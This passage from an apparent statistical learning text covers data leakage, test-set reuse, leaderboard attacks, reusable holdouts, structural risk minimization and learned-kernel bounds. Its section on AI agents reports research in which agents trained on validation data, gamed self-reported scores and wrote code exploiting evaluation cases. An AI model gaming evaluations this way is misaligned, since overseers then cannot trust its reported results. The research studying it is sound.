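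An unbiased estimate does not come with a guarantee either. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) computed the usual 95% confidence intervals from five-fold cross-validation for three algorithms on about 1,800 datasets. Only 55% of the intervals contained the algorithm's performance on a separate half of the dataset. The intervals are too narrow because the usual formula treats the folds as independent, although their training sets overlap.

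### Gene selection

The noise example resembles a real dispute in cancer research. Around 2000, several groups reported that they could classify tumour samples almost perfectly from the activity of two or three genes. They had typically used all the samples to choose those genes from thousands. In *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) re-analysed two of the standard datasets, one with 62 colon samples and 2,000 genes and the other with 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 genes.

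They tried Fisher's linear rule, adding genes one at a time. When they selected the genes before cross-validation, using all the data, the estimated error with three genes was 6.5% on the colon data and 0% on the leukaemia data. When they repeated the selection in every fold, the estimates were about 15% and 5%. They also tried a support vector machine, another linear classifier, removing genes step by step. Over 50 random splits of the colon data into halves, the error on the held-out half was above 15% for every number of genes, and cross-validation with selection inside the folds gave estimates close to that error.

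They then shuffled the colon labels, so that no gene could carry information about them except by chance. Averaged over 20 shuffles, the error estimate with genes selected outside the folds was close to 0 for 128 genes and about 10% for eight, while the corrected estimates were between 40% and 45%. This is the clearest evidence in the paper, because the low error on shuffled labels cannot reflect real biology.

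Papers on this subject use "external" cross-validation in opposite senses. Ambroise and McLachlan use the term for the correct procedure, in which selection takes place inside the folds. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, use it for the faulty procedure, in which tuning takes place outside them.

### Steps that ignore the labels

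Preprocessing can be unsafe even if it doesn't use the labels. The memorising rule, for example, stores inputs and never uses a label. Many practitioners nevertheless believe that preprocessing without labels is safe. Moscovich and Rosset quote a leading textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, which allows analysts to pick the 1,000 features with the highest variance before cross-validation because this selection doesn't use the class labels.

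Moscovich and Rosset construct a preprocessing step with the same defect. It leaves every input in the dataset as it is and replaces any other input with one fixed point x₀. If the true relation is y = x and the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, linear regression after this step has a squared error of 0 on the validation data. On new data, every prediction is the same, so the error is at least 1 regardless of the size of the dataset.

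The same step invalidates a generalization bound. Suppose half of all messages are spam, a linear filter on ten continuous features separates the two kinds perfectly, and the engineer applies the step to the 1,000 training messages before fitting. The training error is 0, and the VC bound for ten features limits the risk to 0.387. But the step turns every new message into x₀, so they all get the same label and the risk is 0.50.

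Moscovich and Rosset also study ordinary steps, since nobody would use this one on purpose. In one case, the analyst starts with p features of equal true variance and keeps the one with the largest sum of squares over n training examples and one validation example. That feature may have the largest sum partly because its value in the validation example is extreme. An extreme value magnifies any error in the fitted coefficient, so the validation error is higher on average than the error on new examples, which played no part in the selection. The bias vanishes as n grows with p fixed, but with n fixed it grows roughly like p/n.

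A pessimistic bias can still do harm. Moscovich and Rosset simulated an analyst who kept the eight features with the highest variance out of 100. With 20 to 25 training examples, the fitted model looked worse on validation data than a model that always predicts 0. The fitted model was actually better, so an analyst who trusted the comparison would have discarded it.

Grouping rare categories can push the error in the other direction. Suppose there are C equally common categories, each with a noiseless response, and a rule merges every category seen only once in the whole dataset. The predictor outputs 0 for merged or unseen categories. With one validation example and n training examples, the bias is about −(n/C)e^(−n/C). Its magnitude is greatest when n = C, where the validation error is about 0.37 and the true error about 0.74 for large C. The validation example counts as one appearance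 of its category, so that category avoids merging if it appears even once in the training set, whereas a new example's category usually has to appear there twice. With noisy responses or a larger validation set, the bias can change sign.

These practices are common. Moscovich and Rosset examined the 20 papers published in *Science* from January 2017 to July 2018 that used cross-validated prediction, and concluded that seven had preprocessed the whole dataset before cross-validation. They did not measure how much this changed the papers' results.

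### Tuning and the choice of model

Choosing the regularisation strength on all the data can also bias the error estimate, even when there are only one or two numbers to set. Cawley and Talbot tested this with kernel ridge regression, a classifier with two tuned settings, the regularisation strength and the kernel width. On 13 benchmark datasets, they compared tuning once on all the data with tuning separately in each fold. Tuning once gave a lower estimated error on all 13. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points and was more than twice its standard error on 11 of them. That is far less than the bias from gene selection, but often about as large as the differences between the learning algorithms that such benchmarks are meant to compare.

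Tuning more settings gives more room to fit noise. Cawley and Talbot replaced the single kernel width with a separate width for each feature, which includes the single width as a special case. On 11 of the 13 datasets, the richer kernel scored better on the tuning criterion, a leave-one-out estimate of squared error, but on eight of those 11 its test error was higher. On the heart-disease data, the criterion improved from 42.6 to 37.0 while the test error rose from 16.7% to 22.8%. The complexity term of a bound should therefore account for the tuned settings, even though there are few of them. A good score on the tuning criterion does not show that the tuning was harmless.

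Their results also show that optimistic bias can arise without leakage. A popular protocol tuned the settings on five training sets and used the medians for every later experiment. In a simulation where all training and test sets were separate, this still gave lower error rates than tuning on each training set individually. A median of five tuned values varies less than a single tuned value, so the protocol's error rates came from a better tuning procedure than a user with one training set could run.

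### How common the errors are, and how large

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reviews of published work from 17 fields and counted 329 papers affected by leakage. In the published version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), the count is 294. By May 2024, Princeton University's running list included 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts come from reviews intended to find errors, so they don't give a rate for science as a whole.

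Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined studies that claimed complex models could predict civil wars much better than logistic regression. Once they corrected the leakage, the advantage disappeared. They add that nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. An auditor therefore needs the code and the history of the data.

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how much each mistake inflates a score. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, made 600 paired comparisons across eight datasets, three kinds of model and five random splits. Roth used 2,047 datasets, though not all for every experiment. Both report AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The table shows the average inflation in AUC, in percentage points, when each step uses the held-out data.

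| Step | Sharma | Roth |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | −0.01 | 0.0 |
| Filling in missing values with medians | −0.11 | – |
| PCA | – | 0.1 |
| Feature selection | 1.93 | 0.1, or 1.8 with many features |
| Target encoding | 2.42 | 2.1 |
| Early stopping | – | 0.8 |

Much of the apparent disagreement between Roth and Sharma on feature selection comes from the ratio of features to examples. Roth's lower figure is for typical datasets, where examples outnumber features. The higher figure is for 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten examples. The inflation reached 10 points on some of these, which had about as many features as examples. Sharma added at least 150 noise features to each dataset, which creates similar conditions.

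Target encoding replaces a category, such as the domain a message came from, with the average label of the examples in that category. When a category has c examples, each label contributes about 1/c of the encoded value. With c = 1, the encoded value is the example's own label, and a filter that relies on it memorises the sample. Sharma tested this with categories assigned at random, which could not help prediction. Encoding them inflated the score by 5.87 points with about two examples per category and by 0.61 points with fifty.

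Roth also picked the best of ten model configurations by their test scores and found a gain of 4.0 points over a random configuration. Some of that gain is real, since some configurations are better than others. Roth measures noise by the gain from picking the best of ten random seeds, and attributes about 90% of the configuration gain to noise at around 2,000 examples and about 10% at 10,000. The split is rough, because two of Roth's experiments put the seed gain at 4.5 and 1.6 points. Learning ensemble weights from the base models' predictions caused no inflation when each prediction came from a model trained on folds that excluded the example.

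### When preprocessing bias is negligible

The near-zero results for scaling and PCA come from favourable conditions. Roth's median dataset had 18 features and 1,901 independent examples, so each mean or spread averaged over many examples, and a few held-out ones could hardly change it. Moscovich and Rosset suggest more generally that the bias should vanish as the data grows if the learned transformation uniformly approaches a fixed one and the learner responds only slightly to small changes in its inputs.

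This also helps explain why results on PCA conflict. Moscovich and Rosset cite a 2015 study by Hornung and colleagues, who found that PCA on the full dataset gave over-optimistic error estimates for gene data, where features far outnumber samples. Brain imaging also has small samples and many features. Roth reports that *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024) found that the severity of leakage there depends on dataset size.

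An analyst can therefore expect little bias from a label-free step when the examples are independent, far outnumber the features, and include no rare categories or extreme values on which the step depends. Even then, the analyst can expect this only on average across datasets. Sharma's average of 2.42 points for target encoding includes one dataset with 9.79 points and another with essentially none, because the second dataset's honest AUC was already close to 1.

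A small measured bias also cannot be used in a bound, because a bound needs a statement about every distribution that its assumptions allow. Sharma's −0.01 points for scaling comes from comparing two ways of evaluating a model on eight datasets. For linear filters with unrestricted weights, the algebra above gives the statement a bound needs. If the learner limits the weights, the engineer has to prove how much the hypothesis set can change with the sample, or use a larger set that does not depend on the sample.

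## Making the choice on separate data

The simplest fix is to split the training sample. The engineer randomly divides the 1,000 messages into S₁ and S₂, chooses the hypothesis set using only S₁, and evaluates the standard bound on S₂. The word list, the normalisation and every other choice may then depend on S₁ in any way, however unstable, because S₂ did not influence them.

### Why the proof works again

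Suppose the engineer sees S₁ before anyone draws S₂. The set H_{S₁} is then fixed, and the n examples of S₂ are drawn independently of it and of each other. Every step that failed earlier is now valid with S₂ as the sample. Replacing one example of S₂ leaves the set unchanged, so the largest gap changes by at most 1/n and McDiarmid's inequality applies. Exchanging examples between S₂ and a ghost sample doesn't change the set either, so the random signs are independent of it. For the same reason, every split of the double sample has the same list of labellings, so the VC count is correct.

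For each possible S₁, the bound fails on at most a fraction δ of the draws of S₂. Averaging over S₁ cannot raise that fraction above δ, so the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of both samples. A learner that memorises S₁ is wrong on every input in S₂, so its error there is 1 and does not understate its risk, which is also 1.

The engineer can still fit the final weights on all 1,000 messages, including S₁, as long as the training error in the formula is the error on S₂. This works because, once S₁ has determined the hypothesis set, a uniform bound covers every member of it. If the engineer chooses ten words using 500 messages, the VC bound on the other 500 adds 0.515, compared with 0.387 when the ten words are fixed in advance and the bound uses all 1,000 messages.

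The engineer can also finish the whole job on S₁, so that the hypothesis set contains one predictor. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, for n = 500 and δ = 0.05, a margin of √(ln(20) / 1,000) = 0.055. This is the ordinary holdout method. It has no complexity term, so the margin is the same for a filter on ten words and for a large neural network. (PAC-Bayesian methods, which come later, can use the first part to learn a prior instead.)

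### The price of the split

The engineer usually trains several configurations on S₁ and keeps the one with the lowest error on S₂. With 100 configurations, the hypothesis set has 100 members, and the union bound raises the margin to 0.087. Other splits of the 1,000 examples give the following margins.

| Held out | Left for training | One predictor | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 0.122 | 0.195 |
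| 200 | 800 | 0.087 | 0.138 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.055 | 0.087 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.041 | 0.065 |

Holding out more data leaves less for training, so the predictor being tested is worse. Seldin notes that there is no standard answer to how much to hold out, because that depends on how fast the learner improves with more data. Suppose 1,000 messages are available and a filter trained on t of them has risk 0.05 + 20/t. Training on 900 gives a risk of 0.072 and a typical certified value of 0.194. Splitting the messages evenly raises the risk to 0.090 but lowers the typical certified value to 0.145.

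Many practitioners try to avoid this loss by retraining on all 1,000 messages after the test. Here that would lower the risk to 0.070, but the bound doesn't cover the retrained filter, because S₂ has influenced it.

Splitting the data can also lead to a worse model or a looser bound. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) describes an earlier study of support vector machines on 118 datasets, in which reserving an extra set for the final choice of configuration made the chosen models worse. In the earlier example with 100 examples and 10,000 noise features, counting all 20,000 candidates gave a bound of 0.554. Selecting the feature on 50 examples and testing it on the other 50 typically gives a bound of 0.50 + 0.173 = 0.673.

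### What cross-validation guarantees

Cross-validation seems to avoid the trade-off because it uses every example for both training and testing. Rerunning the whole pipeline, including preprocessing, for each of ten folds gives an unbiased estimate of the average risk of predictors trained on 900 examples.

A high-probability guarantee is harder to get because the folds are not independent. Within each fold, however, the predictor is independent of its 100 test examples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. Its proof bounds the mean of an exponential function of the deviation. That function is convex, so the average deviation over the ten folds obeys the same bound as the deviation in one fold. With probability at least 95%, the average risk of the ten predictors is therefore at most the cross-validation estimate plus 0.122, the same margin as for a single held-out tenth. The estimate is often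 more precise than that, but proving it requires assumptions about the learner.

Even this guarantee is about the ten predictors from the folds, whereas practitioners normally deploy an eleventh, trained on all the data. For example, suppose that the correct label is always 1, and that a learner outputs the constant classifier 1 when it receives 900 examples and the memorising rule when it receives 1,000. Cross-validation then estimates the risk as 0, although the deployed predictor has risk 1. Nobody would build such a learner, but a theorem about the deployed predictor needs an assumption that excludes it, for instance that the output is stable when the learner gains or loses a tenth of its data.

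### How held-out data turn into training data

A test set is no longer held out once an analyst uses it to choose between predictors. Seldin describes an analyst who tunes a nearest-neighbour classifier on validation data, measures its error on a test set and dislikes the result. The analyst then tunes a neural network in the same way and keeps it because its test error is lower. Because the analyst used the test set to make this choice, the network's test error is a biased estimate of its risk. The effect is small here, since the test set influenced neither predictor's training. A union bound over the two candidates raises the margin on 500 examples from 0.055 to 0.061.

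The problem is more serious when the results determine the next candidate. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on competition leaderboards that exploits this. In a variant of the attack, the engineer starts with 100 filters that label messages by tossing coins, each with a risk of 0.50. The engineer tests them on 500 held-out messages, reverses every filter that is wrong more than half the time, and combines all 100 by majority vote. After the reversals, each filter is right on about 51.8% of the held-out messages, and the vote is right on about 64%. The engineer reports an error of 0.36, adds the margin of 0.087 for the best of 100, and claims a risk of at most 0.45, but the vote's true risk is still 0.50.

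The margin is wrong because it covers only the 100 filters, and the vote was not one of them. Different test results would have led to different reversals, and there are 2^100 possible patterns of reversals. A union bound over all of them has a margin of 0.269 and gives a valid bound of 0.63. More generally, Blum and Hardt show that the attack can produce a bias of order √(k/n) with k submissions, whereas picking the best of k predictors fixed in advance produces a bias of at most order √(ln(k)/n).

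Ordinary analysis can have the same effect. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated 20,000 examples with random labels and 10,000 random attributes, and held out half of the examples. Their analyst kept only attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough in both halves and had the same sign, then combined the 500 most strongly correlated into one classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out half was over 63%, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Checking each attribute on the held-out half, which looks like good practice, had made that half part of the training data.

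### Limiting the feedback

One remedy is to forbid reuse of the holdout data. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) compares this with pre-registration in the empirical sciences, where researchers specify the whole experiment in advance. The alternative is to allow reuse but restrict what the analyst learns from each test.

Restricting the feedback helps because it leaves fewer possible candidates for a union bound to cover. Suppose an engineer tests 100 candidates in turn on 500 held-out messages and sees each exact error rate before choosing the next candidate. Each rate can take 501 values, so there are 501 possible second candidates, 501² possible third ones, and about 501^99 possible last ones. A union bound over all of these has a margin of 0.786.

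The Ladder of Blum and Hardt reports a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed step η, only when a submission beats the previous best by more than η. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. Errors lie between 0 and 1, so the best score can improve at most about 1/η times. The times and scores of these improvements determine the whole history, so the number of possible candidates after k submissions is at most (4k/η)^(1/η + 2). Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound then show that, with a suitable η, the reported best score is within order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the lowest true risk so far, a bound that depends on k only through a logarithm. No method can achieve an error below order √(ln(k)/n), even for classifiers fixed in advance.

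Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tell the analyst only whether each candidate beat the best so far, which is one bit of feedback, and stop testing after a preset number of improvements. If the limit is seven improvements in 100 tests, there are about 1.1 billion possible histories up to the seventh improvement, far fewer than 501^99. With 500 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, the margins compare as follows:

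| Candidates and feedback | Margin |
|---|---|
| One predictor, tested once | 0.055 |
| 100 predictors fixed in advance | 0.087 |
| 100 in turn, one bit each, at most seven improvements | 0.163 |
| 100 in turn, Ladder with a step of 0.15 | 0.419 |
| 100 in turn, exact error each time | 0.786 |

These guarantees hold even against the worst possible analyst, and the actual bias is usually much smaller than they allow. When Blum and Hardt ran their attack on 4,000 simulated labels, a version of the Ladder that sets its own step showed only a small bias, while the bias of a standard leaderboard grew quickly. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle machine-learning competition, and the Ladder added its protection while producing nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard. The Ladder assumes one account per participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015)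 gives a guarantee in which the required number of examples grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

In the reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues, the analyst has free access to the training part of the data but can query the held-out part only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each candidate, Thresholdout compares the training error with the held-out error. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training error, and the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. Otherwise, it returns the held-out error plus random noise and deducts one from a budget B. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

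The noise makes the procedure differentially private, which means that changing one held-out example barely changes the probability of any sequence of answers. Anything the analyst computes from the answers inherits this property. The candidates therefore can't depend strongly on individual held-out examples, which they would have to do to overfit the held-out data.

The theorem covers k adaptively chosen candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer is within τ of the true risk, as long as fewer than B candidates so far have a training error more than τ/2 away from their risk. The number of held-out examples must be at least of order

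(ln(k/δ) / τ²) × min{ B, √(B ln(ln(k/δ)/τ)) }.

The first factor is the sample size that k candidates fixed in advance would need, so adaptivity multiplies the required sample size by roughly √B. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with n, provided few of them overfit the training part.

The constants hidden in this formula are very large. For 100 candidates, a budget of ten, τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the conditions in the proof require about 13.8 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues used much smaller settings in their simulation than the proof requires. Thresholdout gave accurate estimates on the random labels and led to a good classifier when 20 attributes carried a weak signal. This is encouraging evidence for the method, but the theorem gives no guarantee for an engineer with 500 held-out messages.

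### How much reuse harms in practice

Two studies in 2019 found much less harm from reusing test data than the worst case allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks on which researchers had tuned models for almost a decade. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

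Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of models hardly changed. If overfitting to the old test sets had caused the drop in accuracy, later models should have lost the most, because they had more rounds of tuning behind them. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Changing only how often annotators had to agree that an image belonged to its class moved average ImageNet accuracy by 14 points. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a statistical bias in how the replication had matched the difficulty of the images. After they corrected it, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Neither result rules out a loss from test-set reuse that is the same for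 all models, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge.

Kaggle provides a cleaner test, because its public leaderboard and its final ranking usually use random parts of the same test set. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compares the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was within two points, and it was about as often negative as positive. Five had larger gaps, but one of these used a non-random split, and the others had very small test sets or data from only seven people. The top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, showed some signs of it, typically about one point. As protection, Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest at least 10,000 test examples, which is 20 times as many as the engineer's 500 held-out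 messages.

Researchers have offered several explanations for the small effect. Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts who only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder. Recht and colleagues add that standard training methods produce only a limited range of models, perhaps few enough for a uniform bound to hold. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), image classifiers also make highly similar predictions, so testing another one adds less risk of a misleadingly good score than the union bound assumes. Other work from 2019 suggests that test sets with many classes are harder to exploit and that analysts react mostly to recent results. Recht and colleagues found little in their data to favour one of their two explanations over the other.

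### Automated search and AI agents

Automated search can test far more candidates than a person can, and it often works with small validation sets. Schneider and colleagues re-analysed published tuning runs to see how often a search replaced a configuration with one that had a better validation score but a worse test score. They excluded about 38% of the runs, in which tuning had barely improved the test score. In about 60% of the remaining runs, the final configuration had the best test score of all those that had held the top validation score during the search. In about 10%, it had a worse test score than the first configuration tried. The results varied widely between collections of runs. One collection had almost no such losses, while two had them in more than half of their runs.

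A generalization bound limits the gap between a model's measured error and its true error, but it doesn't show whether the search chose the best configuration. A search can choose the best configuration even when its validation scores are far too optimistic, in which case only the reported error is wrong. Schneider and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison on 64 datasets, in which Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to choose the next configuration, had more optimistic validation scores than random search but found slightly better models.

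AI agents that write and run their own experiments can change any part of the pipeline in response to a score. Bertran and colleagues let agents based on the language model Claude Opus improve models on eight tasks, with up to several hundred attempts per task. The agents saw only validation scores, and a separate holdout set showed no overfitting. Replacing the scores with one-bit feedback didn't make the final models worse. For the five classification tasks, which had 5,000 to 50,000 validation examples, the one-bit feedback also gave valid 95% intervals with margins of 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points.

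But when the agents could read the validation examples and had instructions to maximise the validation score at all costs, some trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was better than the holdout result by more than 10% in relative terms.

Bertran and colleagues used the same agents to test another explanation for the rarity of overfitting, that successful strategies have short descriptions. If a few words capture everything in a strategy that depends on the validation data, few strategies were possible, and a union bound over the descriptions applies. They had one agent compress each strategy into 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave the text to a fresh agent with no access to the validation data. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. In the experiment with open access, even 128 tokens did not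 reproduce any of the 38 overfitted results.

The formal guarantee from this argument is much weaker than the experiment suggests. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, a union bound over all 32-token descriptions gives a margin of about 0.196 and covers only the fresh agent's model. It also assumes that the language model was not trained on the validation data.

Other work on agents reports larger problems. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions for AI agents, in which choosing each final submission by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. This overstates the harm from overfitting, because choosing by test score also rewards luck on the test set. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to reuse of the validation data, agents that game the scores they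 report themselves, and bugs that inflate scores. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) finds that language models searching for better programs can write code that exploits the particular cases used to evaluate it, even when they aren't instructed to cheat. A small gap in the experiments with score-only feedback is therefore no evidence that the gap would be small for an agent that can read the validation files or compute its own score.

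Agents have one advantage over human analysts, who can't choose afresh once they have seen the results. An agent can be reset and rerun to find out what it would have chosen on other data. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) does this with resampled versions of the data, to detect whether the results influenced the agent's choice of analysis and to correct the reported p-value if they did.

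## Listing the possible hypothesis sets in advance

Holdout methods leave fewer examples for training. To avoid this, an engineer can list, before seeing the sample, every hypothesis set they might choose based on the data, and account for the choice with a union bound over the list. They can then use all m examples to choose the set, fit the predictor and compute the bound. Vapnik's structural risk minimization is based on this idea.

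### What a choice from a list costs

Let H_1, H_2, … be the list, which may be infinite, and give each set a positive weight w_k so that the weights add up to at most 1. Now apply the Rademacher bound to each H_k with δw_k in place of δ. The bound for H_k fails with probability at most δw_k, so the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every k and every h in H_k therefore satisfy

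R(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + 2 Rad_m(H_k) + √( (ln(1/δ) + ln(1/w_k)) / 2m ).

The only new quantity, ln(1/w_k), raises the bound by at most √(ln(1/w_k) / 2m). Since the inequality holds for all the sets at once, the engineer can use any method to pick k after studying the sample. The same argument works with the VC bound. With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, choosing between two model families of equal weight raises the last term from 0.039 to 0.043.

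The weights, like the list, must be fixed before anyone sees the sample. *Reliable and Efficient Inference of Bayesian Networks from Sparse Data* points out that they can express prior probabilities, but the bound does not rely on that reading. If the weights are badly chosen, the bound still holds but is looser. Priors, covered later, extend the idea from a list to a continuum. A common choice of weights is w_k = 2^(−k), the example in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026). Another is 1/(k(k+1)), which also sums to 1. The two choices give similar bounds for the first few sets, but for the thousandth, with m = 1,000, the last term of the bound is 0.590 with the first choice and 0.092 with the second.

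This puts a price on the ten words that the engineer selected from 1,000 labelled messages, for which the VC bound of 0.387 was invalid. Suppose the engineer had at least fixed a vocabulary of 10,000 words beforehand. There are about 2.7 × 10^33 ways to choose ten of them, so with equal weights ln(1/w) is 77. The VC term stays at 0.348, the last term rises to 0.200, and the valid figure is 0.548. With a vocabulary of 50 words it would be 0.462, well below the 0.676 for linear filters on all 50. (The count of 20,000 noise predictors was the same calculation with two predictors in each set.)

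The engineer can also list choices that take continuous values, by rounding them. Suppose ten features lie between 0 and 1, and the engineer centres each on its sample average, rounded to two decimals. That gives about 10^20 possible centrings, and the last term becomes 0.157. The deployed filter must then use the rounded averages. This term is large for a step that barely depends on any single example, and bounds based on stability can be tighter.

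The list also has to include whatever the engineer would have tried after a disappointing result. If the engineer tested three model families but would have tried a fourth had those failed, the list has to include all four.

### Which set to pick

The bound holds for any choice of k, so one can choose the set and predictor with the smallest right-hand side. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi analyze this rule in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*. They take any upper estimate of the risk of the best-fitting predictor in each set, add √(ln k / m), and choose the set with the lowest total. On average, the resulting guarantee is worse by at most order √(ln k / m) than if the best set had been known from the start.

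The quality of the choice depends on the quality of the estimates. VC penalties allow for the worst possible distribution, so they can lead the learner to choose sets that are too simple. Koltchinskii, in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, proposes penalties computed from the sample instead, and notes that the VC penalties are conservative upper bounds on them. Bartlett and colleagues consider a related penalty, the largest difference, over the hypotheses in a set, between the errors on the two halves of the sample. For classifiers, one can compute it with existing software by flipping the labels in the first half and training as usual, since a classifier that fits the altered sample well is wrong on the first half and right on the second. These penalties use the sample to measure the sets on the list, but the list is still fixed in advance.

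### Regularisation

Regularisation limits the size of a predictor's weights, and practitioners nearly always tune the limit on the data. Take linear predictors f(x) = w·x on inputs of norm at most 1, with labels y of plus or minus 1. Let the loss be 1 when y·f(x) is at most 0, 0 when it is at least 1, and 1 − y·f(x) in between. This loss is 1-Lipschitz, meaning it never changes faster than the prediction. It is also never smaller than the 0-or-1 error, so an upper bound on the expected loss also bounds the error rate.

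The Rademacher complexity of the predictors with norm at most Λ is at most Λ/√m, regardless of the number of features. The predictor that best matches random signs σ_i has w in the direction of Σ σ_i x_i, and its average correlation with the signs is Λ‖Σ σ_i x_i‖/m. Because the signs are independent, the cross terms cancel on average, and the mean squared length of Σ σ_i x_i is at most m. Applying a 1-Lipschitz loss to the predictions does not increase the complexity.

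Suppose the norm limits in the list are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the kth limit has weight 1/(k(k+1)). For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bounds on the gap are as follows.

| Learned norm | Limit used | Weight | 2Λ/√m | Last term | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.0400 | 0.0136 | 0.0536 |
| 2 to 4 | 4 | 1/6 | 0.0800 | 0.0155 | 0.0955 |
| 4 to 8 | 8 | 1/12 | 0.1600 | 0.0166 | 0.1766 |
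| 8 to 16 | 16 | 1/20 | 0.3200 | 0.0173 | 0.3373 |
| 16 to 32 | 32 | 1/30 | 0.6400 | 0.0179 | 0.6579 |
| 32 to 64 | 64 | 1/42 | 1.2800 | 0.0183 | 1.2983 (vacuous) |

Suppose training returns a predictor with norm 3.2. It belongs to the second set, so the engineer can claim a gap of at most 0.0955. Substituting 3.2 into the formula for a fixed limit gives 0.0640 + 0.0122 = 0.0762, but no theorem supports this smaller figure. The bound may fail on different samples for different limits, so it could fail more than 5% of the time when the limit is chosen from the sample. The gap may well be at most 0.0762 here anyway, since Rademacher bounds are usually loose.

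Rounding 3.2 up to 4 accounts for 0.016 of the difference between the two figures, and dividing δ among the sets accounts for 0.003. A finer list, with each limit 10% above the last, would put the predictor in its thirteenth set, whose limit is 3.45, and lower the bound to 0.0893.

Accounting for a tuned regularisation strength loosens the bound only slightly. The bound uses only the final norm, so it holds whether that norm came from cross-validation on the same sample, early stopping or a guess. But the list of hypothesis sets is built for a fixed representation of the inputs, so it no longer covers the pipeline if the engineer also divides each feature by its spread in the sample.

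### Learned kernels

A kernel defines a set of implicit features, and a predictor built from it is linear in those features. If the feature vectors have norm at most 1 and the predictor has norm at most 4, the bound on the generalization gap for a single fixed kernel is 0.092 at m = 10,000. An engineer who uses the sample to pick one of 1,000 kernels can list all 1,000 in advance, which raises the bound to 0.102.

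Usually, though, the learner mixes p base kernels, with non-negative weights that sum to 1 and are fitted to the data. There are uncountably many mixtures, so no list contains them all. But all the predictors of norm at most Λ built from any mixture form one fixed hypothesis set, and researchers have bounded its complexity directly.

One of the first such bounds, by Lanckriet and colleagues, was later shown to be empty because it always exceeds 1, according to *New Generalization Bounds for Learning Kernels* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009). It resembled a bound by Bousquet and Herrmann in *On the Complexity of Learning the Kernel Matrix*. Lanckriet and colleagues also had a bound that does converge as the sample size m grows. It is of order √(pΛ²/m), where the number of kernels p multiplies the squared norm Λ². *Learning Bounds for Support Vector Machines with Learned Kernels* (Srebro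 and Ben-David, 2006) replaced the product with a sum, giving √((p + Λ²)/m) up to logarithms. With 100 kernels and Λ = 4, the numerator is 116 instead of 1,600. The proof uses the pseudodimension of the family of kernels, a version of VC dimension for real-valued functions. For linear combinations, this equals the number of base kernels. The proof also allows negative coefficients.

Cortes and colleagues then reduced the dependence on p to a logarithm. They show that the empirical Rademacher complexity is at most

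Λ √( 2e⌈ln p⌉ / m ),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The reason is that a mixed predictor consists of p separate weight vectors whose norms add up to at most Λ. To match a given pattern of random signs, it can do no better than put everything on the one kernel that matches best, and the largest of p such matches grows only slowly with p. *Regularization Techniques for Learning with Matrices* (2009) reaches the same logarithmic dependence by treating kernel learning as a form of group Lasso, a method that penalises whole groups of weights together.

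With Λ = 4 and m = 10,000, the gap bounds are 0.335 for ten kernels, 0.506 for a thousand and 0.710 for a million. The bound grows slowly as kernels are added to a mixture, but it rises substantially in the first step from one kernel to a mixture. Some of that rise comes from the proof, and Cortes and colleagues expect that the constants can be improved. The older additive bound is far worse at this sample size, at about 19 even for a single kernel with the constants they quote for it. If the mixing weights have a limited sum of squares instead of a limited sum, the dependence on the number of kernels p becomes p^(1/4), and a thousand kernels give 0.912.

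A small generalization gap does not guarantee a good predictor. Cortes and colleagues acknowledge that learned kernels had performed somewhat disappointingly in most experiments.

### Margins and luckiness

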